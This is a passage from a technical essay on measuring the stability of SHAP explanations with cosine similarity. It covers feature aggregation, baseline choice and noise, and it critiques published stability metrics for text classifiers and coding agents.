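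Ghosh used a vocabulary in this way to compare two detectors of biased news writing, averaging each word's SHAP values over all its occurrences. Both detectors had "dubious" and "antisemitic" among their leading words. Averaging works for summarizing a whole model, but a rare word's average can come from a single sentence, so it was sensible of Ghosh to record the number of occurrences.

For a perturbed-input test, it is usually best to record the edits as the program makes them. The program can then pair "gripping" directly with "enthralling" and pair an inserted word with a value of zero. Sometimes a single word is replaced by two. WordNet, a database of English synonyms, lists "motion picture" as a synonym for "film", and the researcher would have to add the values of "motion" and "picture" before comparing the sum with the value of "film".

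No such record exists for two unrelated film reviews. Matching their coordinates by position measures where the influential words appear, while matching by vocabulary measures how many influential words the reviews share. Neither is obviously what people mean when they say a model reasons consistently. A researcher could give partial credit for words with similar meanings, but this would require a second model to measure the similarity, and its errors would affect the score.

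### Adding up tokens or removing whole words

A researcher can get a SHAP value for a word by computing values for its tokens and adding them up, or by treating each word as a single feature, so that the explainer hides or shows all its tokens together. Zafar and colleagues call these the indirect and the direct method. The two methods can give different results even if both calculations are exact.

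Summing the SHAP values of a word's tokens can give a different result from treating the word as a single feature. Suppose "no ailments" is split into "no", "ai", "lm" and "ents", and the model's output is 0.6 above the baseline when all four tokens are visible and at the baseline otherwise. The tokens contribute equally, so each gets 0.15, and summing by word gives 0.15 for "no" and 0.45 for "ailments". If the two words are the features instead, they contribute equally and each gets 0.3. The cosine similarity between (0.15, 0.45) and (0.3, 0.3) is 0.89.

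Summing does not completely remove the tokenizer's influence, because it divides a joint effect by the number of tokens involved, so a word in three pieces gets three shares. The direct method divides the effect by the number of words. If "illness" replaces "ailments" and is one token with the same effect on the model, the summed values become 0.3 and 0.3. The cosine between the two phrases is then again 0.89, although the model treats them identically.

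The two methods agree if the model has no interactions among three or more tokens. Both split the effect of an interaction between two tokens in different words equally between those words, and assign the effect of an interaction within one word to that word. They disagree only if a larger group of interacting tokens is spread unevenly over the words, as in the example. A language model that reads words in context probably has many such interactions.

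Partition SHAP can avoid the discrepancy if its hierarchy keeps the pieces of each word in one group, because it then computes the word's total before dividing it among the pieces. In the example, "no" gets 0.3 and the pieces of "ailments" get 0.1 each, so the total for "ailments" is 0.3, the same as with the direct method.

Using whole words as features has two other advantages. Having fewer features reduces the number of coalitions, from 16 to 4 for "no ailments", and the explainer never has to run the model on fragments such as "ai" followed by a mask token and "ents". The drawback is that the researcher must run the explainer again, whereas anyone can sum token values that have already been saved.

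### Sentences as features

The same choice arises with sentences, which Zafar and colleagues compared with tokens in 2021. They tested four classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) on IMDB film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, for twelve combinations of model and dataset. They compared explanations by top-k Jaccard rather than cosine similarity. For each explanation, they listed the quarter of the features with the highest SHAP values, then divided the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

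They first ran the explainer ten times on each text. When they computed SHAP directly on sentences, the median overlap between runs was 12 to 67 percentage points higher than for tokens in all twelve combinations. When they instead summed token values into sentences, the overlap was higher than for tokens in only three combinations, equal in one and lower in eight.

The number of coalitions probably explains most of this. The average film review in their data has ten sentences, and the budget covered every coalition of them. The same review has 232 words, so its tokens form far more coalitions than any explainer could run. Summing noisy token values afterwards leaves much of the noise in the totals. The Wikipedia results fit this explanation. Those articles average 117 sentences, too many for the budget to cover every coalition, and the direct method gained at most 36 points on them, compared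 with 62 to 67 on the film reviews.

Zafar and colleagues also compared explanations from two models that differed only in their random initialization. For the reviews and the medical abstracts, the explanations overlapped more at the sentence level than at the token level with all four models, but for Wikipedia they overlapped less at the sentence level. With BERT on film reviews, the two lists of top-ranked sentences were identical in 53% of cases, while the lists of top-ranked tokens were never identical.

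That contrast partly reflects the length of the lists. A quarter of ten sentences is two or three, which can easily match exactly, but a quarter of 232 words is 58. Short lists can also easily have no overlap. When Zafar and colleagues compared the trained BERT model with one whose final layers had random weights, the leading sentences had no overlap in 49% of reviews, compared with 8% for the leading tokens. They count this in favour of sentences, because explanations of a trained and an untrained model should differ. But two random selections of two sentences from ten have no overlap 62% of the time, and two random selections of three have none 29% of the time.

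Sentences are also less precise than single tokens. Zafar and colleagues removed features from each text in order of their SHAP values until the model's prediction changed. For BERT on film reviews, this meant removing an average of 15% of the text with single tokens, 61% with sentences whose values were computed directly, and 68% with sentences whose values were summed. The direct method required less removal than summing in all twelve combinations, which favours it, but removing whole sentences still takes out a lot of unimportant text along with the few words that matter.

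Using sentences as coordinates helps when a perturbation changes words within sentences but keeps the sentences in order. It helps less when comparing two different texts, because it doesn't establish which sentence of one review corresponds to the third sentence of another. If each text has only one sentence, each vector has a single coordinate, so their cosine is 1 or −1 and shows only whether the signs agree.

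### The Explanation Stability Score

All these choices affect how to interpret the Explanation Stability Score of Sakib and colleagues. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, on short film-review extracts from SST-2, labelled positive or negative, and on full reviews from IMDB. For each model and dataset, they sampled training and test texts, computed SHAP values for the tokens with a budget of 100 evaluations per text, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs with the same label.

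They then replaced words in the texts with WordNet synonyms, at a probability of 20%, and computed the score again. The table gives their results and the percentage falls calculated from them.

| Model | Texts | Original | Paraphrased | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 training | 0.1349 | 0.1199 | 11% |
| BERT | SST-2 test | 0.1097 | 0.0945 | 14% |
| BERT | IMDB training | 0.1797 | 0.1593 | 11% |
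| BERT | IMDB test | 0.1493 | 0.1342 | 10% |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 training | 0.1597 | 0.1449 | 9% |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 test | 0.1995 | 0.1792 | 10% |
| RoBERTa | IMDB training | 0.2199 | 0.1995 | 9% |
| RoBERTa | IMDB test | 0.1893 | 0.1698 | 10% |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 training | 0.0079 | 0.0067 | 15% |
| DistilBERT | SST-2 test | 0.0061 | 0.0047 | 23% |
| DistilBERT | IMDB training | 0.0149 | 0.0129 | 13% |
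| DistilBERT | IMDB test | 0.0117 | 0.0099 | 15% |

Sakib and colleagues report a t-test for BERT on the SST-2 test texts (200 samples, t = 2.32, p = 0.021). They conclude that paraphrasing makes explanations less stable, and that RoBERTa's explanations are the most consistent and DistilBERT's the least. They also conclude that the score can detect inconsistent reasoning and misaligned predictions.

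### What the paraphrase test compares

The published algorithm computes one score among the original texts and another among the paraphrased texts. It never compares a text with its own paraphrase, so the fall from 0.1097 to 0.0945 does not measure how much a text's explanation changes when the text is paraphrased.

The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose two texts both have the attribution vector (1, 0), and after paraphrasing both have (0, 1). The group's score is 1 before and after, although each vector has turned by 90 degrees. If two identical vectors instead turn by 20 degrees in opposite directions, each still has a cosine of 0.94 with its original, but the group's score falls from 1 to 0.77.

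In all twelve rows of the table, the explanations of the paraphrased texts are therefore slightly less similar to one another than those of the originals. How much any single explanation changed is unknown.

The p-value also needs caution, because the usual t-test assumes independent observations. If the 200 samples are 200 texts, 100 with each label, they form 9,900 pairs with matching labels, and each text appears in 99 of them. The cosines are therefore not independent, and neither are averages taken over each text's pairs. Sakib and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this. Resampling whole texts, each together with its paraphrase, would be safer.

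They say the fall occurs "even when the predicted label is preserved", but the algorithm has no step that removes texts whose prediction changed. Many words have several senses, so a WordNet synonym picked without regard to context can easily change the prediction. Some of the fall may come from texts that the model now classifies differently.

### The missing alignment rule

The paper does not specify how the score pairs the tokens of two texts with different lengths, though the meaning of the scores depends on it. It mentions padding and cutting inputs to a maximum of 512 tokens, which suggests pairing by position, but that describes the model's inputs and not necessarily the attribution vectors.

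If the score pairs tokens by position, it measures whether influential tokens stand in the same places. There is little reason to expect that of unrelated reviews, and a low score would say almost nothing about the model's reasoning. A positive score could also arise without any real correspondence between the texts. By the sum rule, if the model gives a class a higher probability than the baseline does, the SHAP values for that class have a positive sum and so a positive average. Suppose the values in two long texts are independent draws with the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If the texts are equally long, the cosine will be close to

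$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

A standard deviation of three times the mean gives a cosine similarity of 0.1, and twice the mean gives 0.2. BERT and RoBERTa scored between 0.09 and 0.22. Padding the shorter vector lowers the similarity, by half if one text is four times as long as the other. Cutting the longer vector instead would avoid this reduction, but the part of a text that is dropped would depend on which text it is paired with.

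If the score uses a shared vocabulary, it measures how much the classifications of reviews with the same label depend on the same words. Paraphrasing then lowers it almost automatically. If two reviews share the word "film" and the program replaces each occurrence with a probability of 20%, the chance that both reviews keep the word is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. That would reduce the contribution of shared words by up to 36%, even if the model treated every synonym like the original. The falls for BERT and RoBERTa are smaller, at 9 to 14%, which is plausible because WordNet has no entries for words such as "the" and "and". With a shared vocabulary, the change in wording could therefore account for the whole result.

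Pairing by position leaves room for a similar effect. Rarer synonyms tend to have more tokens, and each extra token shifts everything after it.

### The ranking of the models

RoBERTa scored higher than BERT in all four samples of texts, and BERT scored far higher than DistilBERT. The difference between RoBERTa and BERT may come partly from their tokenizers, which divide the same review differently. BERT and DistilBERT use the same tokenizer, so for the same texts and alignment rule, the gap between their scores (0.11 and 0.006) must come from differences in the SHAP values, caused by the models, noise in the estimates, or both.

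Sakib and colleagues attribute the gap to DistilBERT's smaller size, suggesting that its explanations are simpler and vary less between texts. But explanations that varied less would have a higher mean pairwise cosine. A score near 0 means that the vectors have almost no direction in common on average, which noise alone can produce.

They also conclude that DistilBERT's explanations are more robust to paraphrasing than those of the larger models, but neither the absolute nor the relative falls in its scores support this. DistilBERT's scores fell the least in absolute terms, by 0.002 at most, though they started so close to zero that they could hardly fall further without becoming negative. In relative terms they fell by 13 to 23%, compared with 10 to 14% for BERT and 9 to 10% for RoBERTa. (The paper's text gives DistilBERT's lowest score as 0.0053, but the table above has 0.0047. With 0.0053,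 the largest relative fall would be 15%.)

The fidelity results are a further reason to doubt the ranking. Sakib and colleagues measured fidelity by masking the five tokens with the largest absolute SHAP values and recording how far the model's confidence in its prediction dropped. On the SST-2 test texts, the average drop was about 0.020 for BERT, 0.005 for DistilBERT and 0.0025 for RoBERTa. These drops are surprisingly small for the five tokens ranked most important in a short extract. The SHAP values may have missed the tokens that mattered, or the models' outputs may have depended very little on the text, as they would if the classifiers' output layers had not been trained. Sakib and colleagues state that they fine-tuned all three models, but they report no accuracy figures that would confirm it. Elsewhere in the paper they describe fidelity as a correlation between SHAP sums and model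 outputs, so it isn't certain what the fidelity figures measure.

RoBERTa has the highest stability scores and the lowest fidelity. If its fidelity figures are right, its explanations are the most similar to one another but the worst at identifying the important tokens.

The comparison between labels is also unclear. Sakib and colleagues report that explanations are more consistent for negative texts than for positive ones, and cite 0.0945 as an example of a low score for positive texts. In their table, however, 0.0945 is BERT's score on the paraphrased test texts with both labels combined.

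Even a clean result would rank the three models only under SHAP. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should either test a stability claim with several explanation methods or explicitly limit it to one. Sakib and colleagues partly follow this advice by defining their score as a property of a fixed explainer and a fixed model, and by acknowledging that it inherits the explainer's noise. But their conclusions about which model reasons more consistently go beyond that definition.

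Much of the paraphrase test could be repaired without computing SHAP values for any new texts, because the original and paraphrased texts already have them. A researcher with those values and the list of substitutions could sum the token values within each word, pair each word with its replacement, set aside the texts whose prediction changed, and compute one cosine per text. For 200 texts, this would give at most 200 cosines instead of nearly 10,000, and each would measure how much the paraphrase changed that text's explanation. The usual reruns on the unchanged texts would then show how much of that change was noise.

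## Choosing the baseline and keeping it fixed

Even when the coordinates match, the cosine depends on the baseline, because SHAP values measure how each feature moves the output away from the baseline output. For the model $f = x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2), changing only the baseline can move the cosine between the two explanations from almost 1 to −1.

| Baseline | Attribution vector for (2, 1) | Attribution vector for (1, 2) | Cosine |
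|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, −10) | (12, 11) | (11, 12) | 0.996 |
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 |

These vectors follow from a short formula. In a linear model with weights $w_j$, adding feature $j$ to a coalition replaces its baseline value $b_j$ with its actual value $x_j$. The output changes by $w_j(x_j - b_j)$, whichever other features are present. Averaging the same number over all coalitions leaves it unchanged, so

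$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - b_j)$$

If the baseline is a distribution and SHAP replaces absent features without regard to the present ones, $b_j$ is the feature's average.

When we subtract one input's attribution vector from the other's, $b_j$ cancels, so the distance between the two vectors is √2 in every row of the table. But the cosine depends on the angle between the two inputs as measured from the baseline. That angle is close to 0° when the baseline is far from both inputs and 180° when it is halfway between them.

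In a model with interactions, changing the baseline can also change the distance between two attribution vectors. For $f = x_1x_2$ and a baseline of (0, 0), the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) both get the attribution vector (1, 1), so the distance is 0. With a baseline of (1, 1), they get (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the distance is $\sqrt{2}$.

The baseline matters even more for a group of inputs. Swapping an input with a baseline row reverses the sign of every SHAP value, because the explainer makes the same replacements in the opposite direction. If a researcher explains every row of a dataset and uses the same rows as the baseline distribution, these values cancel in pairs and the attribution vectors average exactly zero. If the vectors also have similar lengths, their mean pairwise cosine will be close to 0, however alike the rows are. A group of nearly identical loan applications can therefore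 have a mean cosine of about 0 when its own rows are the baseline and almost 1 when the baseline is a very different population.

### Baselines for tables

A single reference input, such as a typical approved applicant, is easy to describe and needs no background sample. It suits a reader who wants to know why one applicant got a different result from another. But any feature with the same value in both inputs gets a SHAP value of zero, however much the model relies on it.

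*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that simulate physical systems, recommends a mean baseline for quantities such as density, since zero may be physically impossible. It also advises researchers to report the baseline with the explanation, because explanations from different baselines need not be correlated. On the two simulations where it compared zero and mean baselines, they gave similar faithfulness scores, but similar scores don't make two baselines interchangeable in a cosine test.

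Using an average row as the baseline gives different SHAP values from averaging over the training data, except in special cases such as linear models. Suppose a model outputs $x^2$, and $x$ is −1 or 1 equally often in the training data. The average input is 0, with an output of 0, so the input 1 gets a SHAP value of 1. If the baseline is the training data instead, the average output is 1, so the same input gets a SHAP value of 0.

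The training distribution is a reasonable default for describing how an input differs from the population the model learned from. *RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data has no material effect on explanations unless its distribution differs substantially from the training distribution. This may hold for inputs far from the baseline. In the linear example, moving the baseline from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) leaves the cosine between the attributions for (12, 11) and (11, 12) at 0.995. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are closer to the baseline, the same move lowers the cosine from 0 to −1. Many applicants are close to average on several features, so even a modest shift in the baseline could change their cosine scores.

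A researcher can also restrict the baseline to a subgroup, such as approved applications when explaining refusals. If every refusal has a lower output than the average for approved applications, then by the sum rule every refusal's SHAP values add up to a negative number. This tends to point the vectors in similar directions and raise their cosines. Approved applications may still be the right baseline for a rejected applicant, but the resulting cosines aren't comparable with those computed against the whole population.

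The researcher must also choose between the two ways of replacing absent features that TreeSHAP's versions illustrated. Marginal replacement ignores the values of the remaining features, so it can create impossible rows, such as one for a retired five-year-old. Conditional replacement gives more realistic rows but requires estimating how the features depend on one another, which is difficult with many features.

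The choice between marginal and conditional replacement changes the cosine between the explanations of two inputs, even when both explanations use the same definition. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2), marginal replacement gives attribution vectors equal to the inputs, with a cosine of 0.8. Conditional replacement gives (2.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 2.4), with a cosine of 0.47.

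Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight definitions of this kind on five datasets about credit, fraud, income and maternal health. They trained a fast explainer for each definition in the same way, so that differences between algorithms would not be mistaken for differences between definitions. The feature rankings fell into families, and rankings from a zero baseline did not align with rankings from definitions that draw replacement values from the data. No definition was best on every measure. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, none of the definitions made decisions more accurate, although the explanations increased the reviewers' confidence.

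### Balancing the classes

When one outcome is rare, a random background sample consists mostly of cases with the common outcome. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, proposed using equal numbers of each. They trained a neural network on 21 measurements from intensive-care patients, 8.8% of whom died, and explained it with Deep SHAP, a fast way to approximate SHAP values for such networks. They compared a background sample with 8.8% deaths to one with 50%.

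In plots of SHAP values against feature values, they marked 14 points that departed from the general trend. Balancing the background removed 11 of them, and balancing the explained patients as well removed two more. They then trained new models on only the features that SHAP ranked highest. With the top three features, the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, rose from 0.733 to 0.747. The gain was also 0.014 with four features and had disappeared with nine.

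This is modest evidence for balancing. Liu and colleagues explained only one model, and the gains are no larger than the uncertainty in that model's AUC (0.827, 95% interval 0.814 to 0.841). A point that departs from the trend may also be correct, since interactions can give the same feature value different effects in different patients. And a feature can help a new model predict death without being important to the model under study.

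They did not compute cosines, but a small example shows how much balancing could change them. Suppose a model adds two measurements, each averaging 0 among survivors and 1 among patients who died. If 8.8% of the background patients died, the baseline averages are (0.088, 0.088), and if 50% died, they are (0.5, 0.5).

| Patients | Inputs | Cosine, 8.8% deaths | Cosine, 50% deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
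| Two who died | (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2) | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Two survivors | (0.2, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.68 | 0.72 |

A researcher using the original background might conclude that the model's explanations are consistent for deaths but not for survivals. That difference disappears with the balanced background, even though the model and the patients are the same.

### Baselines for text

In text, a hidden token is usually either deleted or replaced. The replacement can be a mask token, a padding token (normally used to fill short texts up to a fixed length), an unknown token (normally used for words outside the vocabulary), or another word.

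Most of the evidence below on mask and padding tokens comes from integrated gradients, not SHAP. Both methods divide the difference between a model's output and its baseline output among the features. SHAP does this by running the model on coalitions of features, while integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. A baseline token that works well for one method may therefore work less well for the other.

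In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) argued that a padding token's untrained representation may lie close to a particular word, whereas a mask token's is trained to stand in for any word. To compare them, he measured how far a model's predicted probability fell when the 20% of tokens ranked most important were removed. On the film-review extracts in SST-2, switching integrated gradients from padding to masks increased the fall from 0.251 to 0.445 for DistilBERT, from 0.227 to 0.405 for RoBERTa and from 0.235 to 0.345 for BERT.

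Multiplying gradients by inputs requires no baseline, so switching tokens should not affect this method, which makes it a useful check. Its results on this measure hardly changed, but on a second measure, based on log-odds, its result for BERT changed from −0.454 to −0.263. This suggests that something else differed between the two experiments, which makes the gains Enguehard reports on the log-odds measure harder to trust.

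Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, ran a model on inputs containing only mask tokens or only padding tokens. For 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 with masks and 0.80 with padding. They prefer masks because integrated gradients should start from an output near zero.

In their figures, a single mask token gave an output of 1.36, while 25 mask tokens gave 0.05. Two texts of different lengths can therefore have very different baseline outputs even if both use the same mask. By the sum rule, this difference affects the total of the SHAP values. Researchers who compare texts of different lengths should check the baseline output for each one.

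For models without a mask token, Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or a vector of zeros. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which also studies a gradient-based method rather than SHAP, compared these two replacements when evaluating explanations. On Llama and Qwen models, its method ranked the same against competing methods with either replacement. This suggests that the choice has little effect on average performance, but individual attribution vectors could still have changed direction.

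None of these studies tested the unknown token. Tokenizers split rare words into pieces, so this token seldom appears in training and a model can learn little about it.

Even with mask tokens as the baseline, SHAP may give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. BERT's pretraining masked at most about 15% of the tokens, and fine-tuning it as a classifier normally masks none, but some of SHAP's coalitions mask most or all of them.

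*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this during training. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns to recover masked tokens in blocks of text, and each block's tokens are masked with a probability picked at random between 0 and 1. The mask thus comes to mean that there is no information at that position, and the model has already been trained on heavily masked text.

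This seems well suited to SHAP, because the explainer would mask whole tokens. But Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, whose path also passes through blends of a mask and a word. They say the model was trained on these blends, but the training procedure they describe uses only complete masks and complete words. They don't test whether the mask makes SHAP vectors more stable.

A mask of this kind may also change how credit is shared between words. If the model can predict a hidden word from its context, hiding the word may have little effect on the output, and the context gets part of the credit. The attributions should resemble those from conditional replacement more than those from marginal replacement.

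A baseline can use natural words as replacements instead of special tokens. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe software that supports Shapley values with a chosen replacement for each feature. Their example prompt describes Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida. The baseline replaces Dave with Sarah, lawyer with doctor, Palm Coast with Seattle, and Florida with Washington. They recommend replacing a whole city name at once, because changing only "Palm" could create a city that doesn't exist. The software also accepts a distribution of replacements, such as common first names.

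However, natural words used as replacements have their own meanings. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) computes Shapley values for the review "plot is fun but confusing", which the classifier labels negative. In one coalition, the text became "plot is fun but brief", and the classifier gave the negative class a probability of 0.03. Replacing "plot" with "practice" raised that probability to 0.51. The SHAP value for "plot" partly measures how it differs from words like "practice", so drawing other replacements could change it. Lu proposes giving more weight to replacements that provide little information about the class.

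Deleting tokens adds no new words, but it shortens the text and can change the meaning of what remains. *TabSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley-style scores to explain language models that read table rows as text. It notes that deleting the "5" from "Age: 50" leaves an age of 0, so it deletes the whole field, both name and value.

For a BERT-type classifier, the mask token is a reasonable default baseline, mainly because the alternatives are less well justified. A researcher should also repeat the test with a second plausible baseline.

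### Using the same baseline throughout

Both vectors in a comparison should use the same baseline, unless the test is meant to measure the effect of changing it. Suppose a bank explains the input (2, 1) in the linear example against last year's average of (0, 0), and then against this year's average of (1.5, 1.5). The resulting vectors, (2, 1) and (0.5, −0.5), have a cosine of 0.32. The model and the applicant are the same, so the low score comes only from the change in baseline, but a reader could mistake it for an unstable explanation.

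More model evaluations won't remove this difference. The usual safeguard is to save the background rows and reuse them for every input and every model. A baseline computed from each input, such as the average of the input's own values, can't be kept fixed this way, so each attribution vector is measured from a different reference point.

The researcher should choose the baseline before seeing any scores. Otherwise, as the first table shows, they could pick a baseline that gives almost any result.

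### The Behavioral Consistency Metric

Banerjee and Raichura's Behavioral Consistency Metric, the mean pairwise cosine for each coding agent, shows how much can depend on a baseline that nobody chose deliberately.

The data are 9,191 runs by six agents, taken from two public collections. In each run, an agent tried to fix one problem in a software project. The agents use models from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't describe current systems. The 12 features include step counts, message lengths, error rates, the variety of an agent's messages, and the shares of steps spent searching, viewing and editing files or running tests.

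Banerjee and Raichura used a tree ensemble to predict which runs succeeded. They divided the runs into five parts and used TreeSHAP to explain the predictions for each part from a model trained on the other four. The predictor's AUC was 0.690, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so it captured only part of what separates successful runs from failures.

| Agent | Runs | Success rate | Score, all runs | Score, same task |
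|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 946 | 43% | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,938 | 38% | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4o | 116 | 25% | 0.814 | 0.897 |
| Llama 405B | 1,191 | 26% | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 2,000 | 17% | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 2,000 | 15% | 0.086 | 0.319 |

The three proprietary agents score about ten times higher than the three Llama agents. Success rates don't explain the gap, since GPT-4o and Llama 405B solved similar shares of their tasks. The GPT-4o result is the least certain, but its 95% interval (0.713 to 0.906) is still far above Llama 405B's (0.056 to 0.090). These intervals reflect only the choice of runs, not any uncertainty about the baseline.

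The last column averages the scores of individual tasks that an agent attempted at least three times. This controls for differences in task difficulty, and most of the gap remains, although GPT-4o had only four such tasks. The Llama agents score much higher here than across all runs. Banerjee and Raichura's main conclusion is that these agents behave similarly when they repeat a task but have no stable strategy across tasks.

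Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at the same task are less alike than its runs in general (0.564 against 0.766). This would be strange if both scores came from the same tasks, but only 60 tasks had enough attempts to count toward the first score, and they may be unusual. The result therefore calls for some caution. Recomputing the score for all runs on just those 60 tasks would make the two columns easier to compare.

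Banerjee and Raichura also computed the score from the raw features, after subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With this version, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the proprietary agents were no longer clearly separated from the rest. They take this as evidence that SHAP captures the behaviour relevant to success.

They acknowledge several limitations. They did not test other predictors, attribution methods or feature sets, and they expect the order of the agents to be more reliable than the size of the gap. The predictor may have learned to recognise particular agents. All the Llama agents ran in the same software, SWE-agent, so the gap may come from the software instead of the models. Random variation in the models' outputs could also have lowered some scores. The features count actions but don't show whether an agent understood the problem,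 and an agent that fails in the same way every time would score highly.

### Could the pooled average explain the gap?

Banerjee and Raichura describe their baseline as the expected prediction and don't mention a separate background dataset, so it is probably the average over the training runs, which mix all six agents. If so, the earlier point about opposing vectors applies to whole agents. An agent whose runs lie around the pooled average will score low, and one whose runs lie to one side of it will score high, even if both vary equally. They don't consider this explanation. What follows is an inference from their published figures.

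Suppose half of one agent's attribution vectors are (2, 1) and half are (2, −1), while half of another agent's are (0, 1) and half are (0, −1). Both agents' vectors vary by the same amount, but with many runs the first agent scores about 0.8 and the second about 0, close to the scores in the table.

The group sizes are evidence against this simple version. The average attribution vector over the baseline population is exactly zero with marginal replacement and probably close to zero with the default TreeSHAP. The study has 4,000 proprietary runs and 5,191 Llama runs, so to balance the proprietary average, the Llama average must lie on the opposite side of the baseline, 0.77 times as far away. In the example, this would put the Llama vectors at about (−1.54, 1) and (−1.54, −1), giving a score of 0.70. For the score to be 0.07, their second coordinate would have to vary more than five times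 as much. The Llama agents' explanations therefore probably do vary more.

That doesn't mean their behaviour varies more, because a tree can turn a small difference in behaviour into a large difference in SHAP values. Suppose a predictor uses only the number of steps, and lowers the log-odds of success by 1 for runs of more than 50 steps. Two agents have the same number of runs, spread evenly over a range of 30 steps, from 10 to 40 for one agent and from 35 to 65 for the other.

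A quarter of all runs exceed 50 steps, so the baseline is −0.25. Every run by the first agent gets a SHAP value of +0.25, so the agent scores 1. The second agent's runs get +0.25 or −0.75 equally often, so it scores about 0. If we instead subtract the pooled average of 37.5 from the raw step counts, both agents score about 0.69. Banerjee and Raichura found the same pattern, with a large gap with SHAP vectors but no corresponding gap with raw features.

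One of the three clusters consists of short runs, which average 21 steps and have a 35% success rate. Another consists of long runs, which average 104 steps and have a 7% success rate. The proprietary agents are concentrated in the short-run cluster, while the Llama agents are spread over all three. If the predictor treats short and long runs very differently, an agent that produces both will get a low score, even though it may just need more steps for harder tasks.

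One check is to keep the trained predictors and recompute the SHAP values with other baselines. This is practical because the data and code are public and TreeSHAP is fast with only 12 features. One baseline could contain equal numbers of runs from each agent, another only proprietary runs and another only Llama runs. In the step-count example, a baseline made up entirely of runs longer than 50 steps would also give the second agent a score of 1 once its zero vectors were dropped. If changing the baseline similarly changed the order of the six agents, the original ranking would depend on which runs happened to be in the pool.

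Using a separate baseline for each agent would remove the agent's distance from the pooled average. Each agent's vectors would then average about zero, so most cosine scores would fall towards 0 and be a poor measure of consistency. It would be more useful to compare the average squared length of the vectors, which measures how much an agent's explanations vary around their own average. If the Llama agents' vectors were still much longer, only a comparison of the spread of the raw features within each agent would show whether the agents' behaviour varies more or just the predictor's response to it.

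## Setting the number of background rows, coalitions and inputs

A researcher running a cosine test chooses the number of background rows, the number of coalitions to evaluate for each input, and the number of inputs whose explanations to compare. The number of model evaluations is roughly the product of the three, so 100 rows, 2,000 coalitions and 200 inputs require about 40 million evaluations.

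Few researchers have the compute to raise all three numbers, and setting each one too low causes a different error. Too few coalitions add separate noise to each attribution vector. Too few background rows shift all the vectors that share those rows. Too few inputs do not affect the individual vectors but make the average over the group uncertain.

### How noise lowers the cosine

Suppose an input has the exact attribution vector $\phi$, with $M$ features, and two runs of the explainer return $a = \phi + \varepsilon$ and $b = \phi + \eta$. Assume that the errors average zero, are independent between the runs and have variance $\sigma^2$ for each feature. Multiplying out the dot product gives

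$$a \cdot b = \|\phi\|^2 + \phi\cdot\eta + \phi\cdot\varepsilon + \varepsilon\cdot\eta$$

The last three terms average zero, so the numerator of the cosine is $\|\phi\|^2$ on average. The errors do lengthen both vectors, because each feature adds $\sigma^2$ to the average squared length. Replacing the numerator and denominator by their averages gives

$$\cos(a,b) \approx \frac{\|\phi\|^2}{\|\phi\|^2 + M\sigma^2}$$

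With $\|\phi\|^2 = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the cosine between two runs is about 0.91 for 10 features and 0.33 for 200. If four times as many samples cut the variance to a quarter, the cosine for 200 features rises to 0.67. Reaching 0.91 would take 20 times the original number of samples.

Long texts can therefore look less stable than short ones at an equal evaluation budget, even if the model treats both consistently. The example favors the long text because it keeps $\|\phi\|^2$ the same, as if a few words carried the whole effect. If both texts have the same total effect and each spreads it evenly over its tokens, $\|\phi\|^2$ for the 200-token text falls to 0.0125 and the cosine falls to about 0.02.

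The error variances can differ between features, since the formula uses only the sum of the variances. The formula also assumes that the errors average zero, which may not hold. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (a 2026 taxonomy) notes that Kernel SHAP gives exact Shapley values when it uses every coalition, but that sampling introduces bias as well as variance. The formula also works poorly when there are few features and a lot of noise, because the average of a ratio is then not close to the ratio of the averages.

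A rerun test also can't detect the bias that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes if both runs share it. If there is no bias, then by the same reasoning the cosine between one run and the exact vector is about the square root of the cosine between two runs. A rerun score of 0.33 then suggests a cosine of about 0.58 with the exact vector.

Noise lowers the cosine between different inputs just as it lowers the cosine between reruns of the same input. If two inputs have an exact cosine of $c$ and rerun scores of $r_1$ and $r_2$, the observed cosine should be about $c\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. With rerun scores of 0.33, an exact cosine of 0.9 comes out as about 0.3. Dividing the observed cosine by $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$ gives a rough correction, but the result is erratic when the rerun scores are low, so a larger budget is better.

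A small pilot can show how much larger. If two runs agree with a cosine of $r$, multiplying the budget by $t$ should raise it to

$$\frac{t\,r}{1 + (t-1)\,r}$$

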